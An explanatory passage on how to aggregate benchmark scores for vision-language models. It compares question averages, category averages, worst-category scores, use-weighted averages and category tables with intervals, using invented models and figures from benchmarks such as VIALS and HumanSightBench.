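The table shows four kinds of score for the invented Models A and B. For the last row, 90 percent of the questions people ask in practice fall in the three large categories.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question average | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| Category average | 35.5 | 53.5 |
| Worst category | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| Average weighted by use | 86.5 | 80.5 |

**Category averages** stop large categories from dominating, but they depend on how the developers divide the questions into categories. If they merged the seven small categories into one, Model A's category average would rise from 35.5 to 73.8 percent with the same answers. Small categories also make the average noisier. With 1,000 questions in total, Model A's category average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with about 0.7 for its question average.

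Some indexes fix the weights by judgement instead. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 25 percent each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. A benchmark with 70 tasks and another with 3,000 questions each count for 15 percent. The index is mainly text, although some questions include images, and Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning separately. A VLM's position on the index is therefore a weak guide to its visual ability.

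**Worst-category scores** suit uses in which one bad failure matters more than many successes. They are the most sensitive to chance, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually below that category's true accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 percent in each of ten categories. Its worst category will score about 66 percent on average if each has 20 questions, and about 76 percent if each has 300. In the VIALS table, the worst domain for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro is "Other", where they score 14.3 percent, or one question in seven. Requiring a minimum number of questions per category would prevent such results but exclude the rarest categories.

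**Tests weighted by use** measure what most users want to know, but someone has to find out what people do with the model. Lau and colleagues surveyed experts to set the share of each domain in VIALS, and the main domains ended up with almost equal shares, which can't match every laboratory. A laboratory that splits its work evenly between plasmid maps and protein structures would expect 35.7 percent accuracy from Muse Spark 1.2 and 19.1 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol. One that splits its work between gels and cell counts would expect 9.4 percent from Muse Spark 1.2 and 23.2 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol. The weights also go out of date as people's work changes, and rare cases get little weight even when an error there would do great harm.

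**Category tables with intervals** show the profile directly, but they need many questions. Measuring an accuracy near 50 percent to within 5 points takes about 380 questions. Doing this for all 21 abilities in HumanSightBench would take about 8,000 questions, nearly three times as many as it has. Questions that need experts also take many hours to answer. Each independent attempt at a VIALS question, with a written justification, took an expert 16 minutes on average, so a single attempt at 380 questions in each of eight domains would take more than 800 hours. Accepting a margin of 10 points cuts the number of questions to about a quarter.

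A table is also harder to read than one number, and people can pick out the cells they like. Selective quoting is harder when the table gives the number of questions, the interval and the text-only score for each category. The table should also include pass^k for categories where users need consistent answers. Readers can use the category scores and question counts to calculate the question average, the category average or an average weighted for their own use, but they can't recover the category scores from an average.
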